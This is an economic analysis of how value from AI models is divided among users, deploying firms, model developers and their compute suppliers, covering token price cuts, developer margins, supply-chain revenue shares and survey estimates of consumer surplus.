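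Over the same period, by the OECD's count, the number of developers of language models for cognitive tasks rose from 9 to 47, and the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. The number of developers with a model that nobody could beat at its price rose from two to eight in three years, and such leads lasted only a few months. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) says fiercer price competition began in May 2024 and attributes it to a price war started by the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to OpenAI's launch of the inexpensive GPT-4o mini. A statistical test confirms that the trend in prices changed around then. The evidence that competition caused the change is mainly the timing, but OpenAI did not release GPT-4o mini until July.

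For most of 2025, customers did not pay less per token on average, because they kept moving to better models, but that changed in 2026. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, cites data from the software company Vercel in which the average cost per token had dropped to 43% of its April level, although total spending had grown. Customers don't necessarily pay less per task, because, as the OECD points out, AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens.

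Customers also change models quickly. The ten models that made up about 60% of use on OpenRouter in December 2025 made up 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. But much of this switching was between models from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one and barely affected use of OpenAI's and Google's models. On Azure, just over half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their work to a single model. A developer that releases good successors can therefore keep many of its customers even though each model soon becomes outdated.

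Data from OpenRouter probably overstate how readily customers switch models. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of global AI use, according to Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026). *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* describes its buyers as the segment most sensitive to price and ability, and says they do not include large enterprises on negotiated contracts. Developers are also giving customers reasons to stay. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that as tokens become cheaper, developers gain more from services that tie customers to them, such as a stored memory of earlier work.

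### When lower prices bring in more money

A price cut raises revenue if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and reduces it if the elasticity is below 1. If the price halves and the elasticity is 2, usage quadruples and revenue doubles. At an elasticity of 1.1, usage slightly more than doubles and revenue rises by 7%, while at 0.5, usage grows by 41% and revenue falls by 29%.

Higher revenue does not guarantee more cash for compute. If a task costs $1 to run and competition pushes the price from $2 to $1.50, a demand elasticity of 2 raises revenue by a third, but the amount left after running costs falls by 11%. If the running cost falls in proportion to the price, from $1 to $0.75, the amount left also rises by a third. The self-financing loop therefore depends on whether prices fall because AI has become cheaper to run or because rivals are squeezing margins.

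Demirer and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand by comparing the prices that different hosts charged for the same open-weight model. This keeps differences in quality from distorting the estimate, since better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. The estimated elasticity was 0.55 without correcting for quality and 1.08 to 1.11 with the correction. But a host that cuts its price takes some of its new business from other hosts, so the elasticity for the whole market must be lower. They concluded that lower prices probably would not increase total spending in the short run.

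*State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter data, found an even weaker relationship between price and use. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But the analysis compared different models, so differences in quality could hide much of the effect of price.

Demand could respond much more strongly to price over several years. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that firms need time to decide where to use AI and to reorganize their work around it. Use has also grown enormously as prices have fallen. A single seller facing an elasticity below 1 would earn more by raising its price, because it would take in more revenue and have fewer tasks to run. Developers have instead cut prices, which suggests that they fear losing customers to rivals, expect demand to grow in the long run, or both.

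### Two views of developers' margins

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect competition to pass most of the new value to users. They argue that customers might be willing to pay a great deal to keep access to the best models, but that the price they pay depends on the price of comparable models. Even if the leading developers tacitly agreed to raise prices, many customers could move to less capable models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare the Chinese open-weight model MiniMax M2.5, at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6, at $25.

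That comparison also shows how high the limit can be. Many customers paid about 22 times as much per token for Opus, presumably because they thought its work was worth the difference. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the quality gap is worth little in most of the economy, where the way organizations work holds them back more than a lack of intelligence does. They claim only that margins may shrink as sales grow, not that developers can't make a profit.

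In May 2026, Nishball and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38% to over 70% since the start of the year. Most of the increase came from lower costs. In one test on a recent Nvidia chip, software improvements alone raised output from about 1,000 to 14,000 tokens per second. Anthropic had cut the price of Opus by two thirds in November 2025, but customers then moved to it from the cheaper Sonnet, so Anthropic's average price per token rose.

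They gave two reasons why competition would not erode these margins. First, open-weight models were still noticeably worse at real office work than benchmarks suggested, so a cheap one such as Kimi K2.6 put very little pressure on the price of Opus. Second, no developer had enough compute to serve the whole market, so each leading developer could charge according to what its tokens were worth.

Nishball and colleagues also wrote that AI developers were now capturing all the value, but their own examples contradict this if value means what AI's work is worth to users. In those examples, tasks that used to cost thousands of dollars now take a few dollars' worth of tokens. A developer that receives $5 for work worth $2,000 captures 0.25% of the value, even if its margin is 70%. Nishball and colleagues thus agree with Garicano and Saa-Requejo that users keep most of the value, but the two groups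 disagree about how far developers' revenue will stay above the cost of running their models.

The 70% estimate is uncertain. In *Anthropic* (2026), a report for investors, PitchBook inferred a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. Anthropic's accounts for the first nine months of 2026 are consistent with either figure. If all its spending on compute and infrastructure was for serving customers, 43% of revenue would remain. For 70% to remain, nearly half of that spending would have to be for training and other purposes.

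### The price cuts of late 2026

Prices fell sharply soon after Nishball and colleagues published their analysis. The table shows the list prices Woolf collected, in dollars per million tokens. Cached input is text that the model has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation.

| Model line | Input / output / cached input, June–July 2026 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna (small) | 1 / 6 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.50 / 0.01 |
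| OpenAI Sol (medium) | 5 / 30 / 0.50 | 2 / 10 / 0.10 |
| Anthropic Opus (medium) | 5 / 25 / 0.50 | 4 / 20 / 0.20 |
| Anthropic Fable (large) | 10 / 50 / 1 | 10 / 50 / 0.25 |

Prices fell most for small models, where open-weight competitors were closest. DeepSeek had released its open-weight V4 Flash in April at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, and by September Luna cost about the same. Fable's main list prices did not change, and its output price was almost 180 times DeepSeek's. We would expect this pattern if a fallback limits a model's price only when the two are close in quality.

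Even so, the premium for the best models did not last long. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 at $10 for input and $50 for output. On September 29 it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf found comparable to Astra, at a fifth of the price. Woolf also judged Opus 5.5 better than Fable 5.1, which cost two and a half times as much. Nishball and colleagues were right that open-weight models put little direct pressure on prices at the top of the market. The pressure came from competition between the two leading developers and from each developer's own newer models.

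The price of Fable's cached input fell by 75%. Woolf estimates that this made coding with agents 70% to 75% cheaper, which looks too high. Nishball and colleagues put the average cost of coding with agents on Opus 4.7 at $0.99 per million tokens, and cached input made up slightly less than half of that. Before the cut, Fable's prices were in the same proportions to one another as Opus 4.7's, so a saving of about a third is more likely.

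Customers responded quickly, especially those who could switch easily. App developers on OpenRouter spent more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's for 133 weeks in a row, until the week of September 7, according to *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事，但中国大模型已把价格打到冰点* (陈, Tencent News, 2026). At the software company Rippling, Anthropic's models did 57% of the engineers' AI coding work in May and OpenAI's did 16%, but The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* reports that OpenAI's are now ahead.

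Large companies switched more slowly because they have to repeat security reviews and rewrite workflows. Among the US businesses whose spending the company Ramp tracks, 43.8% were still paying Anthropic and 39.8% were paying OpenAI. Rijo reports that Anthropic's prospectus gives a net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, even though switching was easy.

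Anthropic's own price cuts seem to have won business back. 中财网's *Anthropic缓存降价拖累增速 企业份额反超OpenAI* (2026) cites an unnamed research note's estimate that Anthropic's daily token volume in October was 1.5 to 1.8 times the third-quarter level. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October, about 18% above its third-quarter pace. If both figures are right, Anthropic earned roughly a fifth to a third less per token but still took in more revenue. It is unclear how much of the growth came from the lower prices, because Anthropic had also released a better model.

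Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes pay in shares and charges for matching employees' donations, fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third, mainly because of expensive short-term compute. Nolan notes that adjusted profit still rose slightly. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) explains that price cuts also reduce margins unless better hardware or fuller use of chips offsets them.

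Compute remained scarce throughout, yet token prices fell, partly because each chip was producing more. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 needed less compute to serve than Opus 5, and according to the research note relayed by 中财网, revenue per gigawatt of computing capacity had held steady. But scarcity did not protect Anthropic's margin in the way Nishball and colleagues expected. Anthropic had to keep its prices competitive while paying extra for chips at short notice, so some of the gain from the shortage went to companies that rented out compute.

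## What suppliers and deploying firms take

To sell AI work, a developer needs a good model, chips and data centers to run it, a way to reach customers, and customers who know how to use the results. In *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, David Teece (1986) called the things an inventor needs besides the invention itself complementary assets, and used them to explain why inventors often earn little from inventions that enrich other companies.

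When an invention is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever controls the scarce assets needed to sell it. Suppose ten companies know how to make a new vaccine, but only one plant can put it into vials. The companies will bid against each other for time at the plant, and most of the profit will go to the plant's owner. If a patent allowed only one company to make the vaccine, that company could bargain for a much larger share. And if there were plenty of plants, none of them could charge much more than its costs. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, a book chapter in which Teece sets out the same theory, explains that these assets matter more once an industry has settled on a standard design and companies compete mainly on price.

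An inventor can sometimes avoid the problem by buying the scarce assets. This is harder with an enabling technology, which has uses in many industries, because no innovator can in practice own everything those industries need (Teece 2018, *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*). According to *Profiting from Enabling Technologies?* (2021), innovators therefore probably capture an even smaller share of the benefits from enabling technologies than from single-purpose inventions. AI models are a good example of an enabling technology, since the same model can draft contracts and write software.

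### Following a customer's $100

The research firm Exponential View has estimated how spending on generative AI is divided among companies. Adding up their revenues would count the same money several times. The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, a summary of the firm's 2026 report, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 to Cursor, which sells a coding application. Cursor pays about $60 of this to a model developer, which pays about $30 to a cloud company to run the model. The three companies' revenues add up to $190, but the customer spent only $100.

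Exponential View's breakdown ends with the cloud company, because it treats chips as the cloud company's equipment. A rough calculation can extend it to chips. Bloomberg News' *AI sales start to justify data-center spending boom, report says* (2026) gives the report's figures for the first quarter of 2026 as $25 billion of AI sales and about $21 billion of depreciation, which is the cost of data centers and chips spread over their years of use. The Business Engineer's summary indicates that cloud companies received the $25 billion. At the same ratio, depreciation comes to about $25 of the cloud company's $30. Chips make up about 60% of the cost of a new data center and wear out in about six years, compared with 14 for the building, so they account for roughly $20 of the $25.

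Most of that $20 stays with the chip designer. DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* reports that in the same quarter, Nvidia received $81.6 billion for its chips and other designers received about $15 billion. Together, they paid TSMC $22 billion, or about 23 cents per dollar of sales, to manufacture the chips.

| Company | Receives | Pays to the next company | Keeps, before its other costs |
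|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Model developer | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Cloud company | $30 | about $20 | about $10 |
| Chip designer | about $20 | about $5 | about $15 |
| Chip factory | about $5 | | about $5 |

The amounts in the last column are not profits, because the developer has to pay its staff and train new models out of its $30, and the chip designer has to buy memory out of its $15. The last three rows mix chips bought over several years with early 2026 prices.

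Exponential View's division for the industry as a whole is very different. In the first quarter of 2026, cloud companies kept 82% of the money, model developers 11% and application companies 7%. (DeLong's figures from the same report are 75%, 17% and 8%.) Developers' share seems to be this low mainly because the total includes not only customers' payments but also, as Exponential View's founder Azeem Azhar says in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, what developers pay cloud companies for training. Investors supply much of that money. DeLong's description of the quarter's $30 billion as payments by customers is therefore too simple, and the 11% understates how much of their customers' money developers keep.

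Exponential View puts total spending at $110 billion for the year to June 2026, excluding China. Its analysts estimated the revenue of about a thousand companies and checked the result against the number of chips in use. The total is unaudited, but other work suggests it is about right. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) adds up the sales rates AI vendors had disclosed, removes double counting and arrives at $100–135 billion a year worldwide. Only $63–73 billion of business revenue had support that would satisfy an auditor.

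By Azhar's figures, developers' share rose from 9% to 11% in the year to the first quarter of 2026 while the total tripled, so the amount they kept nearly quadrupled. Their revenue before paying suppliers is a much larger share of the market. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year when the whole market was approaching $200 billion.

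### Why scarce suppliers can take a developer's gain

Suppose a chip produces work worth $10 an hour to a developer, whose other running costs are $1 an hour. Several developers have equally good models, and all of them want more chips. If a chip rents for $4 an hour, a developer earns $5 an hour on each one, so it would rather offer $5 or $6 than go without. When cloud companies rent to the highest bidder, the rent rises toward $9. If the price of the work then doubles to $20, the rent rises toward $19 and developers are no better off.

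A developer with a better model can keep part of the gain. If its work sells for $12 an hour and everyone else's for $10, it only has to outbid rivals who can afford $9, which leaves it about $2. A long contract at an old price would also protect it until the contract ends.

Cloud companies face the same problem with their suppliers. Nvidia can charge them more if they all bid for its chips, and TSMC can charge Nvidia more if only TSMC can make those chips. Exponential View compared competition at each stage using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares, which is 10,000 for a single seller and 1,000 for ten sellers of equal size. The Business Engineer reports a score of 4,775 for chips, about 2,600 for both hosting and applications, and 1,594 for models. The score for models is based on tokens and includes heavy use of cheap open-weight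 models. The model market is more concentrated when measured by revenue, because OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of the money.

When compute prices rise, a self-financing developer has less cash left after serving customers, and each dollar it reinvests buys fewer chips. If suppliers had charged Anthropic 10% more in the first nine months of 2026 and it had kept its own prices the same, it would have paid an extra $1.9 billion, more than a quarter of its operating cash flow.

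### Why Nvidia and TSMC did not charge more

In early 2026, some suppliers raised their prices as this reasoning predicts. Nishball and colleagues reported in May that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year and that one-year rental contracts for the H100, an older Nvidia chip, cost 40% more than in October 2025. But Nvidia and TSMC, which had the fewest rivals, had hardly changed their prices.

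Nvidia's forthcoming Rubin system was the clearest example. It would cost buyers $38.10 per watt of capacity, compared with $37.40 for the previous system, but would do more than twice as much computing per watt. Nishball and colleagues calculated that a cloud company could rent out a Rubin chip for $4.92 an hour and earn its usual return of about 15% a year. If customers paid the same price per calculation as on the older system, they would pay $12.25 an hour. Nvidia could therefore have raised its server prices by about 40% and still given both cloud companies and their customers good reason to buy. The $12.25 is a theoretical maximum because it assumes customers can use all of the chip's advertised speed.

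TSMC's most heavily used advanced production process, N3, was under even more pressure. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite projections that AI chips' share of N3's output would rise from 9% in 2025 to 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. TSMC still kept its prices fairly stable.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo think Nvidia and TSMC kept prices low to build up the market and earn more from it later. Nishball and colleagues suggest that Nvidia also feared antitrust scrutiny and did not want to drive customers to other chips. TSMC has long preferred steady relationships to high prices in good years, partly to protect its profits in bad ones. But Nishball and colleagues also think both companies priced too low by mistake, because they had not noticed how quickly AI's work had become more valuable. If so, the low prices may not last. Nishball and colleagues expect Nvidia to move toward basing its prices on the value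 of its systems, and TSMC to ask for longer commitments and larger advance payments.

This restraint complicates Garicano and Saa-Requejo's second thesis, that scarcity mainly enriches chip and memory makers. When these suppliers charge less than compute is worth, the cloud company or developer holding the contract gets the difference. Nvidia still earns a gross margin of around 75% on its systems, but in early 2026 it was taking less of the additional value than it could have.

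Other suppliers took a larger share later in the year. Three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need, and Azhar says they had sold their output a year ahead. In Exponential View's projections of demand five to ten years ahead, memory was the tightest bottleneck. But memory makers' gains may be temporary, because they lost most of their profits after earlier booms.

Companies with data centers ready to use could also charge high prices. SpaceX agreed to supply compute to Anthropic for more than $1 billion a month. Azhar calculates that in 21 months this contract alone would pay back the roughly $26 billion SpaceX had invested, although the equipment should last about six years. Nvidia's moderate prices therefore did not help Anthropic when it had to rent compute at short notice in the third quarter.

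OpenAI and Anthropic are now designing their own chips and financing their own data centers, partly to keep money that would otherwise go to suppliers. This could save them Nvidia's margin and some of the cloud companies' margin. It helps less with bottlenecks further up the supply chain, because Nvidia's main competitors also depend on TSMC's N3 process and the same memory makers.

### Fees for reaching customers

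Cloud companies control access to many business customers, as well as to data centers. For example, a large company that already uses Amazon's cloud service has approved its security and pays it a regular bill, so it can easily buy an AI model through Amazon. This helps explain why 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud marketplaces. By Peterson's figures, the cloud companies kept about 16% of those sales as fees, which came to $351 million, or 7.6% of Anthropic's total revenue. They also received payment for the compute.

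*Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) describes sales on Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models. The customer pays Amazon, but Anthropic is the official seller. Amazon keeps a fee for running the model and a share of the sale. The paper estimates that Amazon earned an operating margin of about 55% on Bedrock in early 2026, well above its margin from just renting out chips.

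Selling through Amazon's Bedrock lets Anthropic reach customers it might otherwise miss and use Amazon's compute without signing a contract for several years. Anthropic pays more for that compute, and its margin on Bedrock sales is slightly below its average. These sales can still increase its cash if the customers would not have bought directly, but a customer who moves from Anthropic's own service to Bedrock becomes less profitable.

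Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI subtracts payments to cloud partners before reporting its revenue (Evans 2026), so the two companies' figures are not directly comparable. Amazon recently began to sell OpenAI's models and Microsoft began to sell Anthropic's, so neither developer now depends on a single large marketplace. Competition between marketplaces could eventually lower their fees.

### What deploying firms control

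Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect most organizations to gain little from a better model. In their third thesis, they argue that to use AI well, a firm needs to reorganize work around it, somebody with the authority to overrule people who object, and its own data, and that all of these are scarcer than good models.

They give the example of a tax authority that wants to find fraud. Existing models can already compare tax returns and pick out suspicious ones. But officials must legally justify each decision against a taxpayer, who can appeal, so a better model would speed up only part of the process. Their historical example is the US government's $27 billion program to digitize hospital records, which began in 2009. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day filling in the records and about a quarter with patients.

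From this, Garicano and Saa-Requejo conclude that much of the gain from AI will go to firms that are good at using it. Their examples are better evidence that the gain depends on how well firms use AI than that those firms will keep it. The hospital program shows that new technology can disappoint when organizations use it badly, but that leaves less value for anyone to capture. And if most law firms learn to work with AI, competition will force them to pass the savings on to clients. By Teece's reasoning, a firm can keep a large part of the gain only if it has something competitors can't easily get, such as a unique set of medical records.

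Even private data may not protect deploying firms' profits. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* models two competing firms that pay to adapt a developer's AI with their own data. In the model, cheaper compute raises the developer's profit but may lower the firms'. Better adaptation makes each firm's product more attractive, but its competitor can improve too, and both pay the developer for the work. Rules that help consumers compare quality also raise the developer's profit and lower the firms', while rules that promote price competition between the firms can do the opposite.

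Slow reorganization also limits developers' revenue directly. According to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Garicano and Saa-Requejo, AI agents handled less than a tenth of activity in nearly all business functions. Coding is the main exception, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that better models are very valuable there.

### How fees affect adoption

A developer with no close competitor could take much more from deploying firms. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that buys AI from a single foreign supplier. The supplier charges each firm an access fee, like a subscription, and a usage fee for every unit the firm produces with AI, like a price per token.

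The country has two sectors, and only one can use AI. Firms in that sector make slightly different products, and new firms keep entering until none earns more than its costs. A firm that adopts AI no longer needs unskilled workers. Those workers move to the other sector, where more competition for jobs lowers their wages.

Firms adopt AI only if they can do at least as well with it as without it. Let F be a firm's fixed costs apart from AI, φ the access fee, and σ a measure of how readily consumers switch between products. Then

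highest usage fee = unit cost without AI × [F / (F + φ)]^(1/(σ−1)) − cost of skilled labor still needed per unit

Suppose a product costs $10 per unit to make without AI, and a firm using AI still needs $3 of skilled labor per unit. F is $64,000 and σ is 3. With no access fee, the supplier can charge up to $7 per unit. With an access fee of $36,000, the first part of the formula falls from $10 to $8, and the supplier can charge only up to $5, because firms have to recover the access fee through lower unit costs. If it charged more, some firms would do better to drop AI. Athey and Scott Morton call this limit the adoption frontier.

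Adoption itself lowers the limit when displaced workers' wages fall, because producing without AI then costs less. If that cost drops from $10 to $9, the highest usage fee a supplier can charge without an access fee drops from $7 to $6. Cheap human labor then holds down the price of AI, just as a cheap open-weight model does.

Because new firms can enter freely, deploying firms make no lasting excess profit in this model. The supplier typically raises its fees to the limit, so consumers get little of the saving. Access fees also reduce the number of firms. At a given national income, the $36,000 fee reduces it by 36%, which is equivalent to prices 25% higher because the model's price index counts lost variety as a price increase. Usage fees raise prices directly, so consumers buy less. Both kinds of fee send money abroad, which lowers national income and therefore demand for the products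 made with AI.

A seller with a fixed number of customers would normally keep its usage fee low, so that they buy a lot, and profit from the access fee. Here the access fee drives some customers out of business, so the supplier generally uses both fees. If the government caps only one, the supplier raises the other.

Unskilled workers can suffer what Athey and Scott Morton call a double harm. Cheap AI may lower their wages, and if the supplier later raises its fees, the products these workers buy become more expensive. Their old jobs return only if the fees rise enough to make firms abandon AI. Skilled workers may gain if firms using AI still need them.

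The model is theoretical and does not estimate the size of these effects. The national loss would be smaller if the supplier's profits stayed in the country, and competition between developers would keep fees well below the limit. The model still shows that a higher capture share can reduce the value available to capture. A developer may raise more cash for compute by charging lower fees to more customers.

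### Developers' moves into their customers' businesses

Developers have responded to their position between suppliers and deploying firms by trying to sell more than model access. The simplest way is to sell finished applications. When a customer buys a coding tool from Anthropic or OpenAI instead of from Cursor, the developer receives the whole $100 in the earlier example instead of $60. If designing, selling and supporting the tool costs $25, the developer keeps an extra $15. Selling the tool directly therefore increases both its capture share and its cash.

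Azhar expects developers to sell applications mainly in fields where customers will pay most, such as finance and law, and thinks ordinary businesses prefer a product made for their industry to a general model. But companies that build on a developer's model may switch suppliers if the developer starts competing with them, and some customers worry that the developer will learn from their data and then enter their business.

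Deployment companies, which help customers install AI and reorganize their work, generate less cash per dollar of revenue because they need many employees. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would own a majority of a new one, the OpenAI Deployment Company. Peterson cites a report that the other investors were promised a return of at least 17.5%, with a cap on their profits. These terms could leave OpenAI with little if the business does only moderately well. Peterson uses the consulting company Accenture to show how large such a business might become. Accenture produced $10.9 billion of free cash flow in its 2025 financial year, about 3% of what either developer would need in ten years in the more demanding of Peterson's valuation scenarios.

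On its own, deployment work mostly adds low-margin revenue. Its larger benefit may be that customers who get help use more AI, so developers sell more tokens. Peterson presumes that this is how Anthropic hopes to recover the cost of its training program for engineers. The program would also make a scarce skill more common, which by Teece's reasoning should weaken the bargaining position of consultants and other firms that now have it.

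In December 2025 OpenAI announced an equity stake in Thrive Holdings, which owns service businesses. A minority owner does not count a business's sales as its own revenue, so the stake leaves the capture share unchanged. The stake might let OpenAI benefit from work that AI makes cheaper even if token prices fall, but OpenAI receives cash to spend on chips only if Thrive pays out profits or OpenAI sells its shares at a gain.

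Advertising should raise both developers' capture share and the cash they can reinvest. OpenAI already pays to serve people who use ChatGPT for free, so it keeps most of the revenue from showing them advertisements after covering the extra costs. In March 2026 OpenAI said its advertising pilot had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue in under six weeks. That was still small compared with the more than $3.5 billion it spent on running models for free users in 2025.

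Licensing and drug discovery could give developers a share of much more valuable results. A 2% royalty on a drug with sales of $1 billion a year would bring a developer $20 million a year at almost no extra cost, though the first payment might take many years to arrive. It is unclear whether developers can obtain such terms. In one collaboration, OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments and the biotechnology company Ginkgo ran them in its automated laboratory. The companies reported a 40% lower production cost for one protein system. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work, but neither company has said whether OpenAI receives a share.

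A developer could instead own the drugs. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind, already has its own drug candidates, and Anthropic moved closer to this in April 2026, when it reportedly bought the startup Coefficient Bio. Ownership would give a developer a larger share of a successful drug's value, but the developer would also have to pay for trials and regulatory approval, including for drugs that fail. For years, this spending would use up cash that could otherwise buy compute.

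Customers can also take over the developer's work themselves. The robot maker Figure had worked with OpenAI but decided to develop its own AI, because its robots needed constant, specialized changes and OpenAI had many other priorities. Peterson contrasts this with Ginkgo, which could use GPT-5 without controlling how OpenAI developed it. Developers are therefore most likely to lose customers whose products depend on continually adapting the AI, unless they can do that work better than the customers' own engineers.

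## What users, firms and developers have gained so far

Developers' accounts record what customers paid, but not what a student gained from a free chatbot or how much time a law firm saved. Researchers have to estimate those gains in other ways.

### How much people would want to be paid to give up AI

Most people who use AI chatbots pay nothing for them, so prices can't measure what the tools are worth to them. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead surveyed 2,000 American adults who used generative AI, and kept 1,908 responses after quality checks. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

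One answer reveals little, since someone who turns down $50 might want $60 or $6,000. But chance decided who received which offer, so the share of people refusing each amount indicates how valuations vary among users. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to these shares. In a slightly rearranged form, it is

share who would keep AI at offer p = 1 / [1 + (p/m)^b]

Here m is the median, the offer that half of users would accept, and b measures how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The median was $11.48 a month. The mean, which is the area under the curve from zero to $500, was $124.50 a month. Multiplying the mean by 115.3 million users and 12 months gives $172.3 billion a year for the US.

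This amount is consumer surplus, because people who give up AI also stop paying for it and account for that saving when they answer. The value created is this surplus plus what users pay.

### Why the mean is eleven times the median

The study does not report b, but its mean and median imply a value of about 0.41. A b that low means users' valuations vary extremely widely. On this curve, more than a quarter of users would give up AI for a month for $1, while the 29% who would want more than $100 account for about 93% of the total surplus.

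The total therefore depends heavily on the users with the highest valuations, which the survey measures least accurately. The curve implies that about 18% of users would refuse even $500. These users account for 70% of the $172 billion, even though the calculation counts each of their valuations as only $500. Capping valuations at $200 instead would give a mean of about $64, and capping them at $1,000 would give about $200. With no cap, the mean implied by this curve would be infinite.

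Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the $500 limit conservative, because some people value AI at more than that. But only 12% of respondents refused $500, so the curve seems to put too many people at the top. The first error lowers the estimate and the second raises it, and it is not clear which is larger.

The median describes a typical user better than the mean does, but it can't replace the mean in a national total. If nine people value AI at $10 each and one values it at $1,000, the total is $1,090, but multiplying the median by ten gives only $100. *What AI is actually worth*, a stevenc81 blog post, has this problem because it multiplies the median by the number of users to get $16 billion.

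The researchers' earlier survey, in July 2025, gave a mean of $98, a median of $3.39 and a total of $116 billion. Their latest, in July 2026, gave a total of $183 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the growth since March to new users and report that the average value per user fell slightly.

### Work use and other objections

Nearly half of the respondents used AI for their jobs. Their median valuation was $9.10 a month higher than that of otherwise similar users who didn't, which is a large difference next to a median of $11.48. The difference between regular and infrequent users was even larger, at $36.90. The study includes no matching figure for the mean, so one can't subtract the value of work use from the $172 billion.

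Stevenc81 argues that value from work belongs in business accounts, which is right only for the part that employers receive. If AI lets an employee go home an hour early, the employee gains the hour. The survey probably captures most of what workers gain and little of what their employers gain. Adding its results to an estimate of firms' savings could count some value twice.

A more serious objection is that the question asks how much money people would want to give up these tools, and people usually want more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Stevenc81 cites a review of many studies in which the first amount averaged about seven times the second. Dividing by seven would reduce the surplus to about $24 billion, though the ratio comes from very different goods and may not fit chatbots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues defend their question because users already have these tools.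 But the capture share compares revenue with the most that users would pay, so their figure is probably too high for that purpose.

Stevenc81 also reduces the estimate because people could use web search and other free substitutes. This correction is doubtful, since respondents who imagined a month without any AI had presumably already considered those substitutes. Stevenc81 then asks why only about 6% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for a $20-a-month subscription if AI is worth $124.50 to them. Most users may value it at far less than the mean. It may also be that subscribers pay for the difference between the paid and free versions, which may be small even for someone who would hate to lose both.

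In the survey, valuations did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, or between people who used one tool and people who used several. Users seem to value having AI much more than having a particular company's AI. If so, a developer can charge only for its advantage over the next-best model.

These answers are hypothetical, because nobody had to give up AI or received any money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that a month is short. Someone might lose more than twelve times as much by going without AI for a year as by going without it for a month.

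### What deploying firms report

The most widely quoted evidence for firms is McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), in which 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, a share that had stopped growing. Managers estimate this effect themselves, and few can know what profit would have been without AI. The figure also does not measure value created, because a law firm that passes all its savings on to clients can create a lot of value and report no change in profit.

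Experiments provide better evidence, but mostly about tasks and workers. In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026), Rinehart told a US Senate committee that randomized trials and natural experiments now cover customer support, software development, legal analysis, writing and education. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), among the best known of these studies, examined 5,172 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant gradually. This let the researchers compare agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained most.

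A 15% gain in one job does not translate directly into profit, because the company has to pay for the assistant and saves money only if it has more problems to resolve or can manage with fewer agents. Many firms must also retrain staff and change how they work before they benefit. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* describes this as a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity can stagnate or fall while firms pay for these changes, and rise only later. Flat profits in 2026 are therefore compatible both with large gains in a few years and with small gains that never grow.

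National statistics don't yet settle whether AI has raised productivity. In March 2026, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, aleximas saw signs of AI in newly revised US productivity data, having previously found none. He noted that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Jason Furman agreed. By November, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman was calling the signs "debatable and not large".

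### Work that leaves no record of a sale

Official statistics may also miss much of what AI produces. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* uses the term "dark output" for value that AI creates but that gross domestic product (GDP) and other official figures leave out or distort. GDP is built mainly from sales, so when an employee uses AI to produce a report that the company would otherwise have bought from a consultant, the only new sale recorded is a payment for a few tokens.

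In an example from SemiAnalysis, a firm stops buying a $10,000 personnel service from another company and does the work itself with $10 of tokens. Total GDP does not change, although SemiAnalysis concludes that it falls by $9,990. GDP adds up what each business sells minus what it buys from other businesses. The service company's contribution falls by $10,000, but the firm's rises by $9,990 because it still sells as much to its own customers and spends only $10 on this work. The token seller contributes the other $10.

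The statistics don't show that the gain came from AI. It appears as higher profit at the firm, or as lower prices for its customers once competitors make the same gain. To measure how much value AI created inside the firm, researchers would have to observe the work itself.

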